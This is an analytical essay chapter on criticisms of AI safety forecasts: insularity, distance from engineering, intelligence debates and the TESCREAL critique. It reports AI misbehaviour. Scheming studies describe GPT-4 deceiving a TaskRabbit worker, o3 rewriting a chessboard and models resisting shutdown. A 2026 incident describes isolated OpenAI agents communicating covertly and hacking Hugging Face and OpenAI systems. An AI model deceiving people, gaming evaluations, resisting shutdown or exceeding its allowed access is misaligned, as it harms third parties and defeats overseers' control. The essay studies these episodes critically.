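The special issue of First Monday that carried Ahmed's study was also somewhat insular. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that other venues had not accepted, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf, who wanted the process to be "supportive", thought earlier reviewers had objected partly because the norms of computing discourage harsh criticism of the field. AI safety researchers can defend publishing among friends on similar grounds.

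### A field outside the journals

In late 2025, Transformer published an essay on insularity that accused the AI safety field of not scrutinising its ideas enough. Transformer had a reason to be gentler, because its main funder was the field's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which had recently become Coefficient Giving.

It described a parallel academic world in which young researchers can train, get funding and publish without leaving the community. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to hire someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers.

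David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at the usual machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first reason is the most worrying for a forecaster, because someone who talks only to colleagues will hear few objections that they have not already thought of.

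The clearest harm the essay describes is wasted work. Language researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, kept reinventing existing methods. The essay gives no example of a timeline that went wrong because no outsider had checked it.

Shared information could push dates in a particular direction if companies publish some claims more readily than others. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about how good AI would become than for discussing its drawbacks. Forecasters elsewhere depend partly on what the companies tell them, so if optimistic claims get out more easily, those forecasters will all tend to expect AGI too early. This is one person's account of one company, but it is evidence about the direction of the error, which the formula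 cannot provide.

### The apes and the models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that research on AI "scheming" is repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Scheming means an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its makers do not want.

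The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace imagined taking his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to the African jungle as an interpreter. Terrace documented every exchange between Nim and his trainers, and when he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated request for an orange. After Terrace published his results, the funding collapsed.

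Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the AI research. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. People often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, though a model may have just played badly.

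Summerfield and colleagues also thought that menacing stories made ordinary behaviour look sinister. Researchers may tell a model to pursue its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another was better, might be inconsistent in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could see, none of the main studies had been through formal peer review.

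They connected these faults to insularity. Most of the papers came from a small set of overlapping authors in "a tight-knit community" that had argued that AGI was near, and they saw a constant risk of groupthink. They didn't show that groupthink had caused the faults, and a lone enthusiast could have made all of them. Still, they accepted the evidence that OpenAI's o3 model had tried to rewrite the chessboard in 74% of its games, thought scheming was possible in theory, and praised the field for releasing its data and code.

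All this concerns how models behaved in studies up to mid-2025, so it bears only indirectly on timelines, though people who read too much into one kind of result may read too much into another. But Terrace, an insider who had badly wanted the ape research to succeed, found the error because he kept complete records and counted what they contained. That suggests the community could catch many of its own mistakes if its members recorded their failures as carefully as their striking examples.

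### Critics from inside

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, argued in a post called "The AI Timelines Scam" that money and status were pushing AI forecasts towards early dates. She said that people seeking funding for an ambitious project do better if they say it will succeed soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project won €1.3 billion from the European Union, and many people considered it a failure by 2013.

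Rivalry could have the same effect. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation project set out to build intelligent machines, and some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat from Japan to get money from the US government. Taylor saw a similarity in people who said they must build AGI first because others would build it unsafely.

Taylor also described how insiders could shut out criticism. One organisation said AGI would probably come within twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, because they might help somebody build it sooner. A well-regarded person in AI risk discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments on the same grounds. If the best reasons for a forecast are secret, the group's mistakes are harder to correct, because outsiders can only defer to the forecast or disbelieve it.

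Taylor thought most forecasters were mainly deceiving themselves, and she did not use "scam" to mean that they were knowingly lying. Nor did she claim to be certain that AGI was more than twenty years away. One reader objected that "scam" was the wrong word for honest people with unconscious biases. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said most people he knew with short timelines worked for non-profits.

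The second point is weaker than it looks, because a non-profit that works on AI safety also has a better case for donations if AGI is near. Taylor's evidence is selective, since she picked projects that had promised too much, just as Yudkowsky picked scientists who had expected too little. Her cases show that the incentive exists, but they can't show how much it has shifted the community's timelines.

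In April 2025 Yarrow Bouchard told readers of the EA Forum that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. Bouchard described a subculture of people "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other", from ten years down to two, and thought it intolerant of even gentle criticism. According to Bouchard, most AI experts and superforecasters put AGI closer to fifty or a hundred years away than to five or ten, and most experts doubted that larger language models alone would lead to it. On this view, the community listens to experts mainly when they agree with it.

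The charge of insularity is not quite fair to Karnofsky, who presented a survey of AI researchers alongside his own estimate. But the researchers' dates depended heavily on how the question was worded, so anyone who wants expert support for an early or late date can usually find it. A forecaster can avoid the charge by reporting the answers to both wordings and explaining which deserves more weight.

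The response to Bouchard's post counts against the claim that the group tolerates no dissent. The post drew more than fifty comments. Several people argued in detail about its comparison with Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, and Bouchard agreed that the comparison was confusing and rewrote it. Another reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. But one commenter called Bouchard's figures "somewhat disingenuous", which Bouchard found needlessly hostile. Someone who often gets comments like that may well decide to leave.

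Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the community talks about timelines too much. In *Enough about AI timelines* she wrote that people are drawn to the subject partly because it "feels like a game" in which they can have the right answer. She wants a pause in the development of the most advanced models regardless of timelines, so most changes in the forecasts make no difference to her. She acknowledged that a careful estimate can still be worth making. But if she is right about why the subject appeals to people, some forecasts circulate because people enjoy comparing them, and their being repeated often doesn't show that anyone has checked them.

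### The replies

Defenders say the community did not choose its isolation. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Government agencies offered little money. People who wanted to work on the subject had to find their own funders and colleagues, and for close to a decade there were few of either.

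Early neglect explains how the isolation began, but it is a weaker excuse now that outside reviewers are easier to find than they were in 2010. AI safety has become a popular subject in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

Defenders also say that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is like three years elsewhere. Reviewing in computer science is also poor, and some overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. Researchers across machine learning post their papers online before review, so the community is not unusual in doing this.

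But the hurry comes partly from the forecasts themselves. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explained that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Believing in short timelines then becomes a reason to skip the slow review that would test that belief, and if the belief is wrong, the mistake lasts longer. Quick outside reviews would address the complaint about speed and still test the forecasts.

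Defenders can also point out that members disagree in public, often sharply. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* met more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected. He had asked participants to answer from their own view of the world and not defer to others, which may have brought out differences that would not surface in a normal conversation.

Disagreement rules out the most extreme version of the charge, in which everyone repeats one person's number, but forecasters who disagree can still share a large error. If each forecaster is typically off by ten years and *r* is 0.5, their dates will spread about seven years either side of the group's average, and that average will typically be off by about seven years. The members would see plenty of disagreement among themselves and might never notice their shared error.

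### Paying for criticism

The community also pays people to criticize its ideas, which few movements do. In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest for criticism of their movement. It drew more than 300 entries, and Jennifer Lin won one of the larger prizes for a critical review of the biological anchors report, which was among the movement's most influential forecasts.

Later that year Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund, tried a bolder version. It published its own probabilities for AGI and for a catastrophe, and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved those probabilities past stated thresholds. The contest would have tested directly whether criticism could change a funder's mind, but Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund dissolved before finishing it.

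Open Philanthropy took up the idea in 2023 with its AI Worldviews Contest, asking entrants how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely a catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges could reward an essay for clarifying a question even if it did not change their probabilities. One of the two first prizes went to an argument that financial markets were not pricing in near-term transformative AI, a point Bouchard also raised in 2025. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a new probability that it credited to an entry.

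The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had a more personal sort of scrutiny. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Open Philanthropy published a set of reviews, in which the reviewers' own figures ran from far below 1% to more than 77%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. His stated number did change after the reviews, then, but he did not attribute the change to them. (It was also an estimate of danger, which depends only partly on when AGI arrives.)

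None of these exercises clearly changed a funder's or an author's published timeline. A detailed critique on the EA Forum had a more visible effect in 2025, when Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, promised several changes to its timeline model.

This record is hard to interpret because judges who keep their estimates may have read weak entries or may be unwilling to change their minds. Outsiders could tell more if each judge wrote down a probability before and after reading the entries, with reasons for any change. Tournaments that bring in outside forecasters already collect such before-and-after figures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would go further and require researchers to document their claims and disclose the results of deliberate attempts to refute them, so that outsiders could check the work without first earning anyone's trust.

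## The charge of distance from engineering

Some critics distrust the community's forecasts because the people who wrote the theory behind them did not build AI. Bostrom is a philosopher. Yudkowsky is self-taught and has mostly written about AI rather than built it. Good had worked on early computers, but he was speculating about machines far beyond any he had used. All three set out their main ideas before anyone had built a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, calling the discussion "unmoored" from cognitive psychology, the history of technology and "real AI".

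Someone who has never trained a model may not know what slows the work, such as a shortage of data or an experiment that takes a month. Critics think the theorists skipped these difficulties by treating intelligence as one quantity that can pass the human level and keep rising. If intelligence is many skills, a machine could be far better than people at mathematics and still be unable to run a warehouse. A rising test score would then be a poor guide to the date of AGI, and an intelligence explosion might stall on whichever skill improved most slowly.

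Bostrom told the American broadcaster NPR in 2015 that people owe their power over other animals to intelligence, and that more intelligent machines could have similar power over people. He gave the example of gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that Bostrom would first have to explain which abilities the machine would have, and how it would turn them into power over people who resist.

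### Two arguments against an intelligence explosion

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made the charge in a talk in Zagreb, published on his blog Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He began with the physicists who checked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody has comparable laws for minds.

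Cegłowski's objections were short and mostly comic. He argued that greater intelligence does not guarantee control over less intelligent creatures. Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, and Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a war against emus in the 1930s. He also doubted that an AI could readily make itself more intelligent. People cannot find the part of their own brain that is good at brain surgery and operate on it to become better surgeons. Cegłowski argued that neural networks had no obvious part to operate on either, since they improved mainly when engineers trained them on more data.

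The cat and the emus show that the more intelligent side doesn't always win, though people still decide what happens to most cats. The point about neural networks has since been partly tested. An AI doesn't have to operate on itself, because it can write the software that trains its successor. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), a sceptical column in the Korea Times, cites Anthropic's claim that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. Cegłowski was right that each new model would still need a great deal of training. But his comparison with the bomb also weakens his case, because without laws of intelligence nobody can calculate that a runaway increase in intelligence is impossible.

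François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made a more systematic case in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence always suits a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days on the sea floor. Because people owe most of their abilities to language, books, tools and one another, he doubted that an intelligent machine could achieve much on its own. Finally, he pointed out that science already improves itself by giving scientists better instruments and computers. In his view it still advances at a roughly steady pace, because discoveries get harder and larger groups spend more time coordinating.

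Yudkowsky replied that a mind does not have to be good at every conceivable problem, only at those that arise in a fairly orderly universe, and that people have learned many tasks their ancestors never met. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions about law, which lends his argument some support. But these models learned to do so from human writing, which fits Chollet's view that most human ability lies outside any individual brain.

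Chollet later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and designed puzzles called ARC that were meant to be unsolvable by memorisation. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC, using a very large amount of computation, and Chollet accepted this as a real advance. His claim about self-improving systems is harder to test while people still direct AI research.

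### Diminishing returns

David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at an EA-linked institute in Oxford, questioned the evidence that a self-improving AI would keep improving faster and faster in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up an otherwise fast process, and that chips are approaching physical limits. He also argued that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains, for example in chess ratings.

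Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, more or less agrees about computing power. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes him as writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" behind it. If each step up takes ten times the resources, a company that spends $1 billion on training a model would need $1 trillion for one three steps better, unless it found more efficient methods. Altman thinks the steps are worth paying for because the value of each equal step grows extremely fast.

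The best-known figures on ideas getting harder to find concern computer chips. The Korea Times cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That sounds fatal to an intelligence explosion, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose density doubled twenty times over the period, and the research needed rose by the same proportion each time. Each doubling then raised it by

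18^(1/20) − 1 ≈ 16%.

Suppose AI does the research. Progress then speeds up despite diminishing returns if each doubling of the transistors on a chip lets AI do more than 16% more research in the same time, and slows down if the gain is smaller. The gain might well be more than 16%.

More intelligence might not speed up research that has to wait for factories or experiments. The Korea Times gives the example of the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the cost, and the uranium and plutonium plants for 80%. Intelligence was only a small part of what the bomb required. Still, the United States had a bomb about three years after the project began, so an expensive bottleneck doesn't have to last for decades. Thorstad's point about slow steps is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts of an intelligence explosion than his point about ideas, but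 how big depends on how long each step takes and how much people will pay to shorten it.

### LeCun on language models

The charge of distance from engineering cannot be made against Yann LeCun, who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. According to Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026), he has argued since the early days of ChatGPT that making language models bigger will not lead to AGI or superintelligence.

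He argues partly that text contains too little information about the physical world, which a small child learns about by watching and touching. He has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step, and one mistake ruins the answer, it has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* steps. With an error rate of 1%, its chance is 37% for a hundred steps and about 0.004% for a thousand.

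The formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. If it caught and corrected 99 of every 100 errors, its chance of completing a thousand steps would be about 90%. Newer models do check their work, and OpenAI has announced that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. If the proof is right, errors do not always pile up as LeCun feared. The Korea Times suggests that this is because mathematics and coding give quick feedback and have clear right answers. LeCun's argument still has force where feedback is slow or ambiguous, as in much medical research.

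Semafor's reporter called LeCun's opinion "more or less consensus" but cited no survey. Even if LeCun is right, AGI need not be far away. Companies now combine language models with other kinds of training and with tools, and LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually through a different approach.

### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put less weight on how clever AI becomes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish inventing a method from developing products, and both from the years people and organisations take to adopt those products. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around them. Hospitals have reason to be slow, since one widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and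 Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

Programming is the hardest case for them, because programmers took up AI within a few years. But the 80% figure comes from Anthropic, which is an unusually eager user of its own product. Programmers can also check code by running it, so other work may change more slowly.

Forecasters who expect faster change reply that people had to reorganise work around earlier inventions, whereas an AI that could do everything a remote employee does would fit into existing firms and could do some of the reorganising itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect law, safety rules and habit to slow such an AI too. No such AI exists yet, so neither prediction has been tested. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also mainly about transformative AI rather than AGI, which could arrive in 2030 and still not transform the economy until 2060.

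### Pinker against Alexander

Pinker and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, have argued about intelligence for years. In 2022 they joined a long email discussion with several others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson recalled in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then a leading language model, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

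In September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Pinker takes seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and that he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

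In the first of the four arguments in his letter, he said the doomers treat intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He also thinks it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so no amount of thinking would make it omniscient.

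Alexander replied that his argument did not depend on anything so grand. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point these systems will surpass people. He agreed that progress must level off eventually, but saw no good reason to expect this to happen just below human level. He also listed times when Pinker had doubted that the models would get much better.

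On whether intelligence is one thing, Alexander reminded Pinker that Pinker had written about *g*, the general factor behind IQ tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Alexander cited studies that found something similar in rats and primates, and across animal species, and suggested that animal intelligence might be a simple function of the number of neurons. Total neuron count alone can't explain it, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, though most of them are in the cerebellum. Alexander thought an AI's intelligence similarly depends on its size and training data.

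Alexander conceded that AI is "spiky", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He argued that if it keeps improving, it will eventually be better than people even at its weakest tasks. He compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. People vary in height and width, but a cruise ship is bigger than any of them.

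The joke works because the ship is bigger in every dimension. A spiky AI is more like a long snake, which is longer than a person but not taller. Alexander is right that the snake may grow, but then the date of AGI depends on how fast the weakest important skill improves. A forecaster who looks only at average scores will expect AGI too soon.

AI could keep improving without ever surpassing people. A series that starts 50, 75, 87.5 and halves the gap to 100 at each step keeps rising but never reaches 100. Alexander's case is therefore about the burden of proof. Anyone who expects progress to stop at a particular level should explain why it would stop there. Predicting that AI will pass the human level by a particular date requires evidence of how fast it is improving, as well as evidence that it is improving.

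In November, Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He opened with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI exterminates humanity, and noted that Alexander puts the chance of this between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points to both men, Pinker called such odds "moods with decimal points" and argued that a machine's dependence on human-made chips and electricity protects people. By her account, Alexander expects people to hand over the power. This part of the disagreement is about what people will choose to do, so measuring intelligence more accurately would not settle it.

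### What a common factor proves

Alexander also cited two pieces of evidence about AI models themselves. The first is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared many public language models' scores on standard tests. The weighted average that best captured the differences between models accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. Alexander wrote that it explains about 80% of the variation on *any* benchmark, which is slightly too strong, because the figure is for the tests taken together.

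His second piece of evidence, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because models take overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Its index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with no sign of levelling off.

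In these results, a model's score in programming strongly predicts its score in general knowledge, which makes the index useful for forecasting. The correlation is awkward for Pinker, who sometimes suggests that skills are more separate.

A common factor does not prove that there is a single ability underneath, however. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human tests in 1916. Imagine a huge number of unrelated skills, and tests that each draw on a random 77% of them. About 77% of the skills that one test needs will also matter for any other, so the correlation between two tests will be about 0.77. For *k* tests whose scores all have correlation *r*, the main factor accounts for

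(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. With eight tests, that comes to 80%, although by construction there is no general ability at all. Pinker could accept the 80% and go on believing in many skills. For a forecaster it may make little difference, provided that training keeps improving most of those skills at once.

Language models also differ enormously in size and training, so a strong common factor among them is unsurprising and does not show how much further they can improve. If children aged four to eighteen all took the same tests, one factor would dominate the results, and it would mostly reflect age. Nobody would conclude that the children will keep improving at the same rate until they are forty. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a related criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school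 pupil. It argues that children pass through different stages of development, and that the gaps between school years need not be equal amounts of anything.

Epoch's formula assumes a single dimension, so the index by itself cannot show that there is only one. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for a second and found one he called "Claudiness", a tendency of Claude models to be good at tasks that involve acting on a computer and weaker at vision and mathematics. Benchmarks also tend to use problems that a computer can mark quickly, so the index is weak evidence of how well a model could run a school or calm an angry customer.

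Richard Hanania, a writer who has corresponded with Pinker about AI, suggested that arguments over *g* had primed people to see intelligence as a single scale for all species and machines. Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, interviewed the philosopher Tim Crane, who thinks AI developers understand intelligence too narrowly.

### Builders who share the concern

The community's simplest reply is that many people who build AI are also worried. Hinton won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 he said it was "not unreasonable" for Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, to put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Bengio has become one of the best-known advocates of stronger safety rules. Both men have said that the language models of the early 2020s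 changed their minds, so they were responding to real systems.

The charge no longer fits everyone who took up the ideas of the 2014 theorists, because some members of the community have also done core technical work. Paul Christiano, who had written about AI risk on LessWrong and his own blog, was the lead author of a 2017 paper on learning from human feedback. His team, which included Dario Amodei, showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI's behaviour and asked which was better. The team trained a program to predict these choices, then trained the AI to behave in ways the program rated highly. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code. AI companies later used the method to turn language models into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT.

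### Whose expertise counts

In October 2026 the British magazine Prospect argued that people who build AI were getting too much credit. The alarm that autumn had begun with a junior researcher's resignation, and most journalists assumed that people who make the technology must know best. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She said the press listens respectfully to enthusiasts and doomers from the industry but ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box". On this view, people in the industry exaggerate AI's power whether they predict paradise or extinction, and Prospect thinks this distracts from existing harms such as misinformation and lost jobs.

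Prospect also dismissed AGI as an arbitrary collection of measurable and profitable abilities that has no claim to describe human intelligence. That may be right as psychology, but an employer deciding whether to replace an accountant doesn't need a theory of intelligence, and machines that could do most intellectual work would matter whatever people called them.

Bender's argument is stronger when she asks for many kinds of expertise. An engineer can say what a model does in tests, but a biologist knows more about how hard it is to make a biological weapon, and an economist knows more about how fast firms adopt new tools. This is close to Karnofsky's view that no single field covers the question. His allies therefore have to be careful when they cite Hinton's p(doom), because if building AI does not make someone good at forecasting it, Hinton's Nobel prize for that work does little to make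 his estimate more credible.

The people who build AI are not fully independent sources either. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to find funding. Staff who came to AI through Yudkowsky's ideas and now repeat them may be passing on what persuaded them to join. The warnings of Hinton and Bengio are better evidence, because both had worked on neural networks for decades before they raised the alarm. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the danger as a fantasy of outsiders, but it gives much less support to a particular date for AGI.

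### The old theory and the new systems

The British writer Andrew Brown relays an argument from a blogger called Sam that the theory of superintelligence suits an older kind of AI, built on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more, as DeepMind's game-playing systems did. Such a program has something like a goal, and one can easily imagine it pursuing that goal in ways nobody wanted, as the paperclip maximiser does. A basic language model, by contrast, only learns which word is likely to come next and has no longer-term aim.

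The theory also fitted early language models badly in other ways. Yudkowsky's institute had suspected that progress would depend mainly on new software insights, but language models improved largely because companies used far more data and computing power. Bostrom thought it would be very hard to give a machine a grasp of human values, since nobody could write "happiness" into code, yet ordinary text gave language models a good working knowledge of what people mean and want. His warning still holds in part, because he had allowed that a machine might understand what its makers meant and still not care.

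Brown concludes that language models contain no representation of the world, and that attempts to give them ethical principles are therefore pointless. That doesn't follow from Sam's argument, since Sam marvels at how much knowledge of the world the models represent. There is also experimental evidence against Brown's conclusion. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal record of the board.

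Newer systems are also closer to what the older theory described. As Brown explains, companies now train models on programming tasks where a computer can check whether the code works, so the models are again rewarded for reaching a goal. Companies have also given models tools and network access and set them to work as agents. The idea that an AI might seek a reward by unwanted means applies to these systems better than it did to GPT-3.

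In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found ways to communicate, then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, connects the episode with the doomers' old claim that an AI can do great harm without malice. METR, which investigated, judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. The episode resembles a pattern Bostrom described, in which a system with a narrow aim takes over resources that its makers never meant it to have. But the agents were in a test of hacking ability, so hacking was part of their task, and nothing they did required superintelligence.

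## The charge that AGI forecasts express an ideology

Some critics focus more on why the early theorists hoped for or feared AI than on whether they understood it. In "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that a group of linked ideologies drives the race to build AGI, and that these ideologies descend from eugenics. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over her warnings about language models and founded DAIR, a research institute. Torres is a philosopher who was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. If they are right, some people may expect AGI soon because their worldview depends on it, regardless of the evidence.

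### The seven ideologies

Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion with Gebru, that the acronym began as shorthand. The same people kept turning up in several movements, and listing every connection made the paper unmanageable. The letters stand for:

- **Transhumanism**, the view that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically.
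- **Extropianism**, the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism**, which centres on the singularity, usually meaning Good's intelligence explosion.
- **Cosmism**, which adds the colonisation of space and the re-engineering of the universe itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI with a book in 2007, is its main modern advocate.
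- **Rationalism** and **effective altruism**, which Torres describes as attempts to optimise people's reasoning and their morality.
- **Longtermism**, which Torres thinks ties the others together into one picture of what the future should be.

Torres's main example is Bostrom. He is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expects a singularity and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. But Bostrom is unusually well connected, and a typical donor to malaria charities would have ties to far fewer of the seven ideologies.

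### The alleged descent from eugenics

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the history that Gebru and Torres tell. The first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton in Victorian England. Its supporters wanted people with traits they admired to have more children, and people they considered unfit to have fewer. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to "improve" a human being within one generation.

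Transhumanism connects the two waves. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres said that early transhumanists asked why they should stop at perfecting humanity if they could go beyond it. Modern transhumanists generally want individuals to choose their own enhancements, a position philosophers call liberal eugenics. Torres doubts that this would stay liberal in practice.

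Gebru said she had expected only a loose connection between eugenics and AGI and was surprised by how direct it was. She pointed to Goertzel, who in her reading wanted AGI in order to create beings that were no longer human. She and Torres also argue that the old prejudices persist. They cite the community's interest in IQ and its members' approving references to Charles Murray, who is notorious for his writing on race and intelligence.

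Some people in the community accept part of this. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, an EA Forum post, calls it indisputable that efforts to prevent extinction have racist and eugenic precedents, and says that a largely white, male and Western group with plans for everyone should worry about them. But a collection of offensive quotations shows only that some prominent people hold such views. Showing that the views are especially common in the community would require a survey with a comparison group from elsewhere in technology or academia.

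Tracing the history of these ideologies also isn't enough to show that they drive the race to AGI. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AGI don't share the ideologies or may not know how close they are to them. Founders such as DeepMind's Shane Legg cared about AGI long before it was fashionable. But once ChatGPT succeeded, large companies would have had a strong commercial reason to build better language models even without any transhumanist influence.

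### Building for defined tasks

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures, and should stop trying to build a system that can do everything. An engineer who designs a program to find tumours in X-rays can test it on X-rays whose diagnosis is known. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do any task. Companies do test general models for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but those tests don't cover the models' many other uses.

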